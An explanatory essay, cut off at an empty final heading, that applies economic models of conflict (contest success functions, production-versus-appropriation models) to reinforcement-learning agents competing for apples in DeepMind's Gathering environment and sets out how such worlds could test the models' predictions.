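# Predicting when learning agents fight over resources instead of producing them

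## The choice between producing and taking

Conflict economics studies how people, firms and states divide their effort between producing wealth and taking it from one another. In a simple example, two agents share a patch of ground where apples grow back after picking. Each can spend all its time gathering apples, or spend some of it disabling the other agent for a while to have the whole harvest to itself. The attack itself earns nothing, so an agent's only reason to attack is to get more apples.

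Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built such a world at the AI company DeepMind and put two artificial agents into it that had to learn from experience whether to gather side by side or to shoot. Economists have had formal models of the human version of this problem for decades. These models predict the amount of fighting from how much there is to gain, how much is lost by fighting and how able each side is. But they assume rational agents, who work out their best choice before they make it. Learning programs don't do this, so it is an open question how far the models' predictions hold for them.

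### Fighting as a use of effort

In *The Dark Side of the Force*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer describes two ways of making a living, producing resources and taking them from others. He compares them to a runner's choice between running faster and tripping the opponent. The techniques for tilling land differ from those for capturing and holding it. Hirshleifer argues that taking is as "economic" as producing because it responds to scarcity, leaves room for rational choice, and reaches some overall balance through the separate choices of many agents. In this account, two sides can fight without hatred or misunderstanding. A side puts effort into fighting as long as another hour of it brings in more than another hour of work would.

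Production is effort that adds to the total available to share. Appropriation, as Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) use the term in *Economics of Conflict*, is effort spent taking resources from others or keeping others from taking one's own. Defending belongs with taking because guarding an orchard, like raiding it, does not grow more apples. The two agents in the apple world fit the definition a little loosely, because the attacker takes the rival's share of future apples rather than apples the rival has already collected.

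Appropriation need not be violent. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) define conflict as a situation in which each side spends resources on efforts that work against the other side's, rather than combining efforts as people do in a factory. This definition covers lawsuits, lobbying, and arms build-ups without any fighting. It also covers sports and competition for promotion, but these benefit spectators or the employer, so Skaperdas and Vaidya keep the term "pure conflict" for cases without such benefits to third parties. The apple world has no spectators, so it is pure conflict.

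The models predict behaviour by finding an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent would gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for every agent. If both agents in the orchard are shooting, either one may lose by stopping first, even though both would eat better if both stopped.

### From a lottery to swords and plowshares

The distinction between producing and taking is much older than the models of it. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth divided self-interested action into contract, where the people affected consent, and war, where they do not. In 1906 Vilfredo Pareto distinguished producing goods from appropriating them. Economists then worked almost entirely on production and voluntary exchange. Trygve Haavelmo was probably the first economist to model the choice between production and appropriation, in 1954, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that this work had no discernible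 impact.

A more influential line of research began with a dispute about monopoly, which Charles Rowley describes in his introduction to Gordon Tullock's *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005). In 1954 Arnold Harberger estimated the welfare loss from monopoly in the United States at 0.1 percent of national product. In 1967 Tullock argued that this was too low because firms that can obtain a monopoly through politics will spend resources to get it, and society loses those resources too. Anne Krueger later named this behaviour rent seeking. Tullock modelled it as a lottery in which each competitor buys as many tickets as it likes and a single draw awards the prize. Each ticket raises its buyer's chance of winning and lowers everyone else's, and the losers do not get their money back.

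A contest success function turns each side's effort into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. It plays the same role in the theory of conflict as a production function, which turns labour and materials into goods, plays in the theory of production.

The prize in the lottery already exists, but in the models that Hirshleifer and others developed from the late 1980s on, agents fight over what they have produced. They split a limited amount of effort between production and fighting, so the more they fight, the less there is to win. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, examined agents who face this trade-off with no law to protect what they own. The model shows that such agents need not fight, even if they meet only once, although one may dominate the other when they cooperate.

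In *Swords or Plowshares?*, Grossman and Kim (1995) treat attack and defence as separate investments. Their agents can invest in offensive weapons, fortifications or production, and they work out when an equilibrium exists in which nobody invests in offensive weapons and all claims to property are secure. Agents may still have to put effort into fortifications in such an equilibrium. The distinction between attack and defence matters for artificial agents because a designer may give them a way to attack but no way to defend themselves except attacking first, which is a different problem from the one Grossman and Kim solved.

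The field has since grown large enough to fill the *Handbook of the Economics of Conflict* (2024), edited by Morelli, Ray and Dube. Its chapters cover misperception, mismatches of power and ethnic conflict, among other topics.

### The record with people

In *War and conflict in economics*, Kimbrough, Laughren and Sheremeta (2020) compared the main models of conflict with laboratory and field data. They conclude that the data confirm the models' basic implications in many cases but also pose important challenges to the usual modelling approach.

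Models of contests predict the direction of changes in effort better than they predict how hard people fight. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, finds that most predictions of direction hold up in the laboratory. Effort rises with the prize, it falls when luck matters more, and weaker players cut back when they face a much stronger one. One exception is that larger groups tend to beat smaller ones even where the theory predicts the reverse. But people commonly put in substantially more effort than the equilibrium predicts, sometimes so much that they lose money on average. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, add that people differ from one another far more than the theory predicts, and that the excess effort does not appear reliably in every type of contest.

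Proposed explanations for why people overspend include enjoyment of winning for its own sake, a wish to come out ahead of others, impulsiveness and error. If enjoyment of winning is the main cause, a program rewarded only with apples should behave more as the theory predicts than people do, because it gains nothing from winning itself. There is no reason to expect this if the main cause is error, because learning programs make many errors too.

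Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. In wars, elections and lobbying, researchers often see who won but not how much effort each side put in. When they can observe performance, it reflects ability and luck as well as effort, and people choose which contests to enter. In a simulated world, the experimenter can log every shot and every apple, then run the same world again with a single setting changed. However, this world is much simpler than the real one, and someone had to decide what to include.

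### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by rewarding it instead of telling it which actions are right. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and sometimes receives a reward, which is a number the designer has tied to some event such as picking an apple. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, often with some randomness. As the agent tries different actions, training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, so actions that tend to bring more reward become more frequent.

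Attacking is hard to learn this way. Shooting at the other agent earns no immediate reward and takes time the agent could have used to pick apples. The gain comes later, as extra apples while the other agent is away. The agent therefore has to attack by chance, collect the extra apples, and connect them with the attack. Leibo and colleagues made chance attacks likely by having their agents act entirely at random at first, then gradually reducing the share of random actions to about one in ten. Learning methods also tend to give later rewards less weight than immediate ones, and the size of this discount can determine whether the delayed gain from attacking affects what the agent learns.

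A lone agent learns in an environment with fixed rules, but when several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' environment and keeps changing, which makes learning harder. A path to the apples that was safe for the first thousand rounds becomes dangerous once another agent learns to shoot. Leibo and colleagues had each agent treat the other as part of the environment, without reasoning about what the other might be learning, and they describe this as a kind of bounded rationality.

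The learners differ from the economists' agents mainly in how they respond to each other. In an equilibrium, each side's choice is the best response to what the other side actually does. Two learners adjust to what the other did a while ago, and they may settle on an equilibrium, settle somewhere else, or keep adjusting without settling. If their behaviour departs from the prediction, the economic model may misdescribe the incentives, or the learners may have failed to reach the equilibrium.

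### Trained agents and language-model agents

The agents in the orchard are trained agents, meaning they learned their behaviour from reward in the same world where researchers observe it. A language-model agent has already learned most of its behaviour before the test. It runs on a pretrained language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which learned from enormous amounts of human writing. Its developers usually trained it further on other tasks, partly with reinforcement learning. In a test, it typically reads a description of the situation and writes its next move. Its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed throughout, so if it adapts to the other agent, it does so by reading the record of earlier rounds.

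Evidence about one kind of agent therefore does not automatically apply to the other. Suppose that both kinds attack more when apples run short. The trained agent does so because attacking earned it more reward in that world. The language-model agent may have weighed the stakes in the description, but it may also have reproduced a pattern from the many human stories in which hunger leads to theft. If it holds back, that may be because its developers trained it to avoid harm, whatever the incentives in the game. One check would be to reword the description without changing the rewards. This would not affect a trained agent that sees only coloured squares, but it might well change how a language-model agent behaves.

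A trained agent may never discover a complicated attack, however profitable, because it never happens to try all the steps. A language-model agent could propose the same attack on its first move because the idea was in its training text. So when trained agents stay peaceful, that is only weak evidence that language-model agents would too, and fighting among trained agents doesn't prove that language-model agents would fight.

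### Scarcity, attack cost and capability

Many factors could lead an agent to switch from gathering to attacking. Scarcity, attack cost and capability matter most here because they appear in the economic models and an experimenter can set them in a simulated world.

Scarcity is a shortage of the resource relative to what the agents could use. It can make attacking more or less worthwhile, depending on which of two effects is larger. When apples are few, an agent gives up little by spending an hour on an attack instead of gathering, but it also has less to win.

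Attack cost is what the attacker gives up by attacking, such as time, ammunition or money for weapons. It is separate from damage to the victim and from destruction of the resource they are fighting over. If an agent spends ten seconds aiming, those seconds are the attack cost. The minute its victim then spends out of action is damage, and any apples trampled in the fight are destruction. A higher attack cost discourages attacks, and so does destruction, because it leaves less to take. Longer damage can encourage attacks, because the attacker has the apples to itself for longer.

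Even economists have not always treated these quantities carefully. Smith, Houser and colleagues point out in *The Costs of Conflict* that in early models agents took from one another without a battle, so nothing was destroyed. In most later models, fighting destroyed the same part of the prize however heavily the two sides had armed.

Any claim about an agent's capability has to specify whether the agent is good at producing, fighting or planning, because these abilities need not go together or have the same effect. A fast gatherer gives up more apples than a slow one for every minute it spends fighting. In Skaperdas's model, other things being equal, the agent whose resources are worth more in production has less power. Planning ability determines whether an agent can foresee the later gains from attacking now, and whether it can foresee that the other agent will shoot back.

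### Attack and overuse

Agents can harm one another without attacking. If ten programs send jobs to the same server at noon, they may bring it to a standstill, even though each is only trying to get its own work done. This is overuse, which occurs when agents together demand more of a shared resource than it can supply. The harm from overuse is a by-product, whereas an attacker gains only by leaving another agent worse off than before.

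Overusing a shared resource and attacking rivals can look alike, since both leave the agents with less than they could have had. One way to tell them apart is to ask what an agent would do if it were alone. A program alone on the server would still send its jobs, though perhaps not all at once, while an agent alone in the orchard would have no reason to shoot. Some cases are mixed. For example, a program might flood the queue with useless jobs to keep its rivals out, which counts as an attack.

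A contest success function describes attacks but is of little use for modeling overuse, where no side's effort aims at beating the other's. Attacks and overuse also need different remedies. A rule against disabling other agents would not relieve the congestion on the server at noon. A quota might, but if a disabled program's unused share went to the remaining programs, the quota would also give each program a reason to disable a rival.

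## How the economic models predict the amount of fighting

A model of fighting needs a prize, a rule for who wins it (the contest success function), and something else the agents could do with their effort. The predicted amount of fighting is the amount in equilibrium. The form of the contest success function can determine whether peace is possible in the model.

### From effort to the chance of winning

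In Tullock's lottery, a competitor's chance of winning is its own tickets divided by all the tickets sold. The ratio form of the contest success function adds an exponent. If agent 1 puts effort f₁ into fighting and agent 2 puts in f₂, agent 1's chance of winning is

p₁ = f₁ᵐ / (f₁ᵐ + f₂ᵐ)

Agent 2 has the remaining chance. If neither agent fights, each has a chance of one half.

The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how strongly an advantage in fighting effort raises the chance of winning. If agent 1 fights twice as hard as agent 2, it wins 59 percent of the time when m is 0.5, 67 percent when m is 1 (the lottery) and 80 percent when m is 2. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya relate m to luck with a model in which each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. A particular distribution of the random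 factor produces the ratio form, with a higher m corresponding to less randomness. As m approaches zero, the contest becomes a coin toss, and as m grows without limit, the side with more effort always wins.

If an agent cares only about its average harvest, it doesn't matter whether the formula gives its chance of getting all the apples or its share of them, because a 50% chance of 12 apples is worth as much to it as 6 apples for certain.

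Two extensions matter for simulated worlds. When one side has a built-in advantage, such as a wall to shoot from, Skaperdas and Vaidya weight its effort by a number ψ between 0 and 1 and the other side's by 1 − ψ. If ψ is 0.7 and both sides exert equal effort, the favoured side wins 70 percent of the time. When a fight can end with no winner, adding a positive constant to the denominator leaves some chance of a draw.

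In Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, the chance of winning depends on the gap between the two efforts instead of their ratio:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(f₂ − f₁)))

Here exp is the exponential function, and the positive number k plays a role similar to that of m. With m = 1, the ratio form gives a side that puts in 10 units of effort against 5 a 67 percent chance of winning, but a side that puts in 1,005 against 1,000 has hardly more than an even chance. The difference form with k = 0.04 gives 55 percent in both cases, because the gap is 5 in both. Hirshleifer preferred the difference form because an army gains most when it grows from slightly smaller than the enemy to slightly larger, and in this form the chance of winning rises fastest when the two efforts are equal. In the ratio form, it never rises fastest at that point. If m is 1 or less, each extra unit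 of effort adds less than the one before, and if m is above 1, the chance rises fastest while the side is still behind.

### When one side does not fight

Under the ratio form, an agent that puts no effort into fighting loses everything to a rival that puts in any at all. Under the difference form, it still wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(kf₂)), which is 27 percent if k is 0.04 and the rival's effort f₂ is 25. Hirshleifer argues that the difference form is often more realistic because a victor has to find the spoils and carry them off, which takes effort even if nobody resists.

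The choice between the ratio and difference forms determines whether peace can be an equilibrium. Suppose two agents could share a prize V equally without fighting, and each unit of fighting effort costs one unit of the prize. Under the ratio form, an agent facing a peaceful rival can raise its chance of winning from one half to certainty with the smallest possible effort, so peace is not an equilibrium however small the prize. Under the difference form, the first unit of effort raises the chance of winning by only about k/4, which is worth kV/4. If that is no more than the unit's cost of 1, neither agent has a reason to start fighting. With k = 0.04, peace is an equilibrium for prizes up to 100.

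*A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) generalises this condition to other kinds of noise and shows that the difference-form contest always has exactly one equilibrium. That equilibrium may be peace or submission, where one side fights and the other does nothing. In an example of Hirshleifer's, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66 on fighting, while the second spends nothing and still expects about 7 percent of the prize. The ratio form cannot produce submission either.

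The remaining two types in Ewerhart's typology are insurgency and war. In both, at least one side chooses its effort at random from a few levels, which economists call a mixed strategy. In a pure equilibrium, every agent picks a definite level. The difference form has no pure equilibrium for two sides with equal prizes above the threshold, so it predicts a spread of efforts instead of a single number. For contests with three or more sides and very little noise, *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) proves that each side either never fights or sometimes fights almost as hard as the second-highest valuation of the prize would justify. Even identical contestants can divide in this way, so if identical learning agents end up as a few fighters and several bystanders, this does not by itself show that their training went wrong.

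An experimenter who assumes the ratio form will count every peaceful outcome as a failure of the theory, although the difference form might have predicted it. Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to suit an open battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness, and the difference form to suit places with refuges, poor information and tired victors. In the apple world, an agent that never shoots still eats whatever it picks before it is hit, so the ratio form probably exaggerates the penalty for not fighting.

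Jia and colleagues explain that field data have given little evidence about which form is right, partly because the usual proxies for effort, such as casualties or troop numbers, are rough. Effort also depends on past results. For example, one study of professional basketball had to drop games with a lead of 20 points or more after the third quarter, because coaches then rest their best players. Researchers can distinguish the two forms in the logs of a simulated world. The logarithm of the odds of winning, p₁/p₂, rises in proportion to the logarithm of f₁/f₂ under the ratio form, with m as the slope, and in proportion to f₁ − f₂ under the difference form.

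The two models below use the ratio form, as most of the literature does, because it gives simple formulas for the amount of fighting.

### Model A: everything the agents produce is up for grabs

Each of two equal agents has R units of effort. An agent that spends f on fighting has R − f left for production, and each unit of production yields a units of output. All output goes into one pool, and the agents fight over the pool. Agent 1's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the size of the pool:

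U₁ = p₁ × a(2R − f₁ − f₂)

One more unit of fighting has two effects. It raises agent 1's chance of winning the pool, and it shrinks the pool by a. From the ratio form, the rise in the chance of winning is

m f₁ᵐ⁻¹ f₂ᵐ / (f₁ᵐ + f₂ᵐ)²

Since the agents are equal, it makes sense to look for an equilibrium in which both fight equally hard, f₁ = f₂ = f. The expression then simplifies to m/(4f), the pool is 2a(R − f), and each agent wins with a chance of one half. The gain from one more unit of fighting is the rise in the chance times the pool. The loss is a times one half, because an agent suffers from the smaller pool only if it wins. In equilibrium the two are equal:

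(m/(4f)) × 2a(R − f) = a/2

Multiplying both sides by 2f/a gives m(R − f) = f, and therefore

f = mR/(1 + m)

With R = 10, each agent spends 3.3 units on fighting if m is 0.5, 5 units if m is 1, and 6.7 units if m is 2. If a is 1, each agent's expected payoff is 6.7, 5 and 3.3 respectively. Without fighting, each would have 10.

In the middle case, an agent's best reply to a rival that spends 5 is also to spend 5. It then has half of a pool of 10, for a payoff of 5. If it spends 4, the pool grows to 11 but its chance falls to 4/9, for a payoff of 4.89. If it spends 6, its chance rises to 6/11 but the pool shrinks to 9, for a payoff of 4.91. The agent does not match a rival's restraint, since its best reply to a rival that spends only 1 is about 3.5.

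Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive this result for a = 1. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, reach the same figure of one half for m = 1 in a game where players keep what they produce if nobody fights, and a winner decides how much of the loser's output to take. A self-interested winner takes all of it, so the stakes are the same as in the pool. Peace is not an equilibrium in this game, because even the smallest attack on a peaceful player is certain to succeed.

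### Model B: a separate prize

In the second model the agents keep whatever they produce and fight over something else. Each again has R units of effort, and private production yields a per unit. The prize V is there whatever the agents do. Agent 1's expected payoff is

U₁ = p₁V + a(R − f₁)

One more unit of fighting raises the chance of winning by m/(4f), as before, when both agents fight equally hard. That is worth mV/(4f). The unit costs a in lost production, and the agent bears all of this loss whether it wins or not. Setting gain equal to loss gives mV/(4f) = a, and therefore

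f = mV/(4a)

as long as this is below R. Take V = 12, a = 1 and R = 10. Each agent then spends 1.5 units on fighting if m is 0.5, 3 units if m is 1, and 6 units if m is 2. In the last case the two agents together spend 12 units of effort, which could have produced as much as the prize is worth. Each expects half the prize plus 4 units of private output, or 10 in all, exactly what it could have produced without competing.

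Agents fight more over a prize of the same size in model A than in model B. With m = 1 and R = 10, the pool in model A ends up at 10, and each agent spends 5 on fighting. In model B, with a = 1, each agent would spend only 2.5 on fighting over a separate prize of 10. The difference arises because an agent in model A that leaves its work to fight shrinks a pool of which it expects only half, so its rival bears half of the loss. *A comparison of rent-seeking models and economic models of conflict* (1997) also reports that, where the two kinds of model are comparable, agents who fight over their own output spend relatively more on redistribution.

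Adding agents also affects the two models differently. Hausken points out in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* that a new agent increases the total available when agents fight over what they produce, but only adds another claimant when the prize is fixed. Repeating the derivations for n equal agents gives f = m(n − 1)R/(1 + m(n − 1)) in model A and f = m(n − 1)V/(n²a) in model B. In model A with R = 10 and m = 1, going from two agents to four raises each agent's fighting from 5 to 7.5. In model B with V = 12, a = 1 and m = 1, the same change lowers each agent's fighting from 3 to 2.25, although the total rises from 6 to 9.

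### What the symbols mean for artificial agents

The natural unit of effort for a trained agent is a time step. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, R is 1,000, and f is the number of those steps the agent spends fighting. This count is larger than the number of shots because chasing, aiming and guarding also take steps. The yield a is the number of apples an agent gathers per step of undisturbed work. V is the number of apples in the patch the agents fight over, and m depends on how reliably the agent that spends more steps fighting gets those apples.

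Suppose that a is 0.5 apples per step, V is 400 apples and m is 1. Model B then predicts that each agent fights for 400/(4 × 0.5) = 200 steps. Each agent expects 200 apples from the contested patch and 400 from private work, for a total of 600. If neither fought, each would expect 700. For a language-model agent, R might be a budget of money or computing time.

Model A suits a world without safe storage. For example, the agents might carry their apples to an open store, which the stronger side empties at the end of the episode. Model B suits a world where each agent has its own fenced garden and an open orchard lies between them. The apple world of Leibo and colleagues matches neither model exactly, because picked apples are safe, which leaves no common pool to seize, and there are no fenced gardens. An agent that stops to shoot gives up apples from the patch it is trying to secure.

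A researcher can avoid this difficulty by writing the contest success function into the rules of the world. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this on a grid of 10,000 agents that cooperate, defect or fight. The ratio form decides each fight, with an adjustable exponent. However, the model also fixes the fraction of resources each agent stakes on fighting, so agents choose only whether to be fighters, which they do by copying neighbours. Such a model can show how common fighters become, but testing the formulas for f would require agents that choose their own effort.

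### When the formulas hold

Economists usually assume that m is at most 1, which, as Skaperdas and Vaidya note, ensures that a pure equilibrium exists. In model A, the solution for equal agents also holds when m is above 1, because each agent's payoff has a single peak for every positive m as long as the rival does some fighting. The share of effort that equal agents put into fighting, m/(1 + m), is always below 1, so they always have enough effort. An agent with much less effort to spend than its rival may put all of it into fighting. With m = 1, this happens when its R is at most a third of the rival's.

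In model B the limit for two agents is m = 2, where competing earns exactly as much as staying out. With m = 3 and the same numbers as before, the formula gives 9 units of fighting and leaves each agent with 7, when it could have had 10 by working. So one agent drops out, the other cuts its effort to almost nothing, and the first then does better by coming back. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) proves that no pure equilibrium exists in such contests if every contestant's exponent is above 2. Any contestant who stays in would need a better than even chance of winning, and two contestants cannot both have that. One contestant cannot stay in alone either, because it could always win with less effort.

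Fighting in model B also reaches a ceiling when mV/(4a) is R or more, because both agents then spend all their effort on it and a larger prize cannot increase it. This corner solution can mislead an experimenter, since agents that already fight at every step will not respond to a doubled prize, even if they behave exactly as the model predicts. The ceiling can also restore a pure equilibrium when m is above 2. If V is at least 2aR, half the prize is worth at least as much as an agent could produce with all its effort, so when both agents spend everything on fighting, neither has a reason to change.

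Effort in the models can be arbitrarily small, but an agent in a simulated world cannot attack for less than one step. Agents can therefore stay peaceful in model B under the ratio form if the prize V is tiny. An agent that attacks a peaceful rival for one step gains V/2 and gives up a, so it loses more than it gains if V is below 2a.

### What the models assume

Both models describe a single encounter in which the agents choose their efforts at the same time, but learning agents, like most people, meet repeatedly. Lacomba and colleagues had 76 people play ten rounds with changing opponents and ten with the same one. Fighting effort was considerably lower with a fixed opponent, because some pairs stopped fighting altogether, often after fighting heavily at first. To stop, players had to make themselves vulnerable and not take a beaten opponent's output. But repetition can also increase fighting.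 Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that a victory today can weaken a rival for years, so an agent that values the future has more reason to fight now. Agents may also disappear during a longer contest. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) finds that rivals with no authority over them can coexist only if decisiveness is low enough and their incomes stay above the minimum they need to survive. Neither model A nor model B includes such a minimum.

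The models also assume that agents are risk neutral, meaning they care about the average payoff and not how much it varies. This assumption fits trained agents better than people, because reinforcement learning normally trains agents to maximize average reward. An agent is risk neutral about apples only if its reward is proportional to the number of apples. Language-model agents need not be risk neutral, since they may have learned from human text to avoid or seek risk.

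Each agent in the models knows R, a, V and m, and knows that its rival knows them. In *Agentic Markets*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) doubt that this is ever true of artificial agents in real markets, because those agents lack the information about others' costs and values needed to work out an equilibrium.

Finally, the models include no outside authority to enforce agreements. In model B, if two agents could make a binding promise not to fight, each would save mV/4, the full value of the effort it now spends on fighting. If the promise isn't binding, each would gain by breaking it. The models also leave out any destruction of the prize and any loss to the attacker other than the work it gives up to fight.

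An experimenter can vary five quantities in these models, and they enter the two formulas in different places. The entries for the number of agents refer to the n-agent versions.

| Quantity | Example in a simulated world | Model A: f = mR/(1 + m) | Model B: f = mV/(4a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort budget, R | Steps per episode | Multiplies the whole expression | Only sets the ceiling on f |
| Decisiveness, m | How much luck decides a fight | Above and below the line | Above the line |
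| Yield of production, a | Apples gathered per step of work | Cancels out | Below the line |
| Separate prize, V | Apples in the open orchard | Absent, since the agents fight over their own output | Above the line |
| Number of agents, n | Agents in the same world | n − 1 multiplies m | (n − 1)/n² replaces 1/4 |

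## Turning a simulated world into a test of the models

In the example with 400 contested apples, model B predicted that each agent would fight for 200 of its 1,000 steps. If trained agents in such a world fought for 190 steps, the result would support the model, but if they fought for 600, the model would be wrong. Few experiments with trained agents could test a model this way, because their designers mostly wanted to see whether conflict appears at all.

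### What a test has to fix in advance

To test the models, the researcher first matches the symbols in the formulas to the settings of the world. The effort budget R is the length of an episode. The yield a depends on how well an agent gathers as well as on how fast apples grow, so the researcher has to train an agent alone in the world and count its apples per step. To find the decisiveness m, the researcher can script agents that fight for fixed numbers of steps, pit them against each other and record how often each one wins.

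These measurements have to come from separate runs. In model A, fighting takes up a share m/(1 + m) of an agent's effort, which can range from almost none to almost all of it, depending on m. A researcher who chooses m after seeing how much the agents fight can therefore fit nearly any result.

For the same reason, researchers should write down the predictions before training starts. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents to cross a grid on intersecting paths, with a large penalty for colliding. One agent learned to go straight ahead and the other learned to get out of its way. This was surprising at first because the game is symmetric and the agents could have shared the work of avoiding each other. Reddi and Vinnicombe then explained it with the hawk-dove game from biology, in which the best response is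 to be aggressive against a timid opponent and timid against an aggressive one. The explanation is plausible, but they chose the game to fit the result, so the result doesn't test it. A new experiment could test the game's implication that both agents should go straight if a collision reduces an agent's reward less than giving way does.

The contest models make predictions that are unlikely to come true by chance. With R = 10, m = 1 and V = 12, doubling the yield of production from 1 to 2 should leave fighting at 5 units per agent in a world built like model A, because the yield cancels out. In a world built like model B, the same change should reduce fighting from 3 units to 1.5. If fighting fell by half in both worlds, model A would be wrong about these agents, even if its other predictions were accurate.

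Training also involves a lot of chance. An agent's network starts from random weights and its early actions are random, so two runs with identical settings can end differently. Researchers repeat an experiment with several seeds, the numbers that fix these random choices, to see how much the outcome varies. In the crossing game, whichever agent finds the reward first becomes the one that goes straight. Averaging the two agents would describe a half-timid agent unlike either of them, so a test should report the spread of outcomes along with the average.

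Finally, a contest model should predict better than simpler rules do. Suppose each agent fires whenever its rival is in front of it, regardless of what it could gain or lose. When apples are scarce, both agents crowd around the same few trees, so they meet and shoot more often. An economic model might also predict more shooting under scarcity, so finding this in an experiment isn't enough to show that the agents respond to gains and losses.

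### Gathering, 2017

A test of contest models could build on Gathering, the apple world that Leibo and colleagues created, though they did not use it to test such models. Two agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps per episode. Each sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and at every step it moves one square, turns, stands still or fires a beam in a straight line. Collecting an apple earns a reward of 1, and the apple grows back after a set number of steps. An agent hit twice by the beam is removed from the game for a separately set number of steps. The only reward it loses is from the apples it misses.

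The researchers varied how long apples take to regrow and how long a removed agent stays out of play. Slower regrowth makes apples scarcer, and a longer removal gives the shooter more time alone with them. For each combination, the researchers trained the agents for 40 million steps. They measured aggression by the beam-use rate, which is the number of times an agent fired divided by the time both agents were in play.

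Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed the rate of firing, it almost always raised it. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more, as one would expect when the benefit of an attack arrives late. Agents with larger networks also attacked more. Those that learned from a larger store of past experience attacked less, apparently because extra experience improves an agent's dodging more than its aim. When apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even the most patient agents did not learn to attack.

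Removal time, which the paper calls "conflict-cost", is damage to the victim. The label makes sense for the two agents taken together, since either may be the next to sit out, but the experiment did not vary attack cost. A longer removal makes an attack more rewarding, so the agents fought more, as the contest models would lead one to expect. A reader who took the label to mean attack cost would conclude that agents fight more when attack cost is higher, which is the reverse of what the models predict.

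Leibo and colleagues also worked out what kind of game their agents were playing. They took peaceful policies from the worlds with plentiful apples and short removal, and aggressive policies from the worlds with scarce apples and long removal. They then played these policies against each other in every setting and calculated an agent's average reward when both were peaceful, when both were aggressive, when it alone was aggressive and when it alone was peaceful. Most of the settings that formed a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas, where each agent earns more by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if neither attacked. An agent that attacks a peaceful one gets all the apples for a while. Attacking an aggressive agent also earns more than staying peaceful, because two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other and each gets some time alone with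 the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets that time.

These matrices show that the agents had an incentive to attack, but they don't predict how much the agents would fight. A prisoner's dilemma played once has one equilibrium, in which both agents attack, so it can't predict that they will spend 200 of 1,000 steps fighting. The payoffs in the matrices also come from learned behaviour, so they can't independently predict what the agents will learn.

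Gathering has other gaps as a test of the contest models. The paper does not report the number of independent runs per setting, so it is hard to tell how much of a difference in beam use is luck. Random actions also keep the beam-use rate above zero during training. At the end of training, one step in ten is still random and the beam is one of eight actions, so an agent with no inclination to attack would fire about 12 times per 1,000 steps by accident. A test should subtract these shots or switch off the random actions before counting.

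### What removing a rival is worth

A simple calculation shows what a numerical prediction for a world like Gathering might look like. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose each agent can pick at most h = 1 apple per step, and g apples grow back per step in the whole world. While g is below 2, two peaceful agents together pick everything that grows, and each gets g/2. An agent alone gets g if it can pick that much, and otherwise 1. Removing the rival therefore gains it

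min(g, 1) − g/2

apples per step, where min means the smaller of the two numbers. From g = 2 upwards there is no gain, because each agent is already picking as fast as it can.

Suppose an attack takes 10 steps, during which the attacker picks nothing and loses 10 × g/2 apples. The last column of the table gives the removal time at which the attacker gains just enough apples to make up for this loss, if the rival doesn't shoot back.

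| Regrowth g (apples per step) | Harvest alone | Harvest when sharing | Gain per step of removal | Break-even removal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10 steps |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 steps |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 30 steps |
| 1.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90 steps |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never pays |

The gain is largest at middling scarcity, when there are just enough apples to keep one agent busy. It is smaller with fewer apples because there is less to monopolise, and smaller with more because the rival interferes less. The break-even time, however, stays at 10 steps for every g up to 1, because scarcity shrinks the gain and the lost harvest in the same proportion. It rises once g exceeds 1.

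So a perfectly rational agent with a removal time of 25 steps should attack at g = 0.2 just as it does at g = 1, although attacking earns it only a fifth as much. A learning agent may not attack at g = 0.2, because a small gain is harder to notice among the random ups and downs of its reward. The finding that shooting increases with scarcity fits the range between g = 2 and g = 1. To predict behavior in still scarcer worlds, an experimenter has to know where the world lies relative to the peak, and the regrowth time alone isn't enough to tell.

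The more recent version of Gathering in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), where language models write the agents' policies, shows why. Its grid has about 120 places for apples, and each apple returns 25 steps after it is picked. If agents picked every apple as soon as it appeared, the grid would supply about 4.8 apples per step. Four agents could pick at most four per step, so by the calculation above, a group of four or fewer has nothing to gain from removing anyone. Larger groups do have a motive. The removal time is also 25 steps, and because both times are fixed, this version can't show how behaviour changes with either of them.

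The map must also account for the agents' discounting. In Gathering, each step of delay reduced the weight of a reward by 1 percent by default. Having the apples to itself for 100 steps is therefore worth as much to an agent as 63 immediate steps, 200 steps are worth only 87, and no removal time is worth more than 100. At g = 1.8, discounting raises the break-even removal time for a 10-step attack from 90 steps to about 300. An experimenter who ignored the discount would see agents stay peaceful at a removal time of 200 steps and might wrongly conclude that they had failed to learn.

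### Shots that protect the apples

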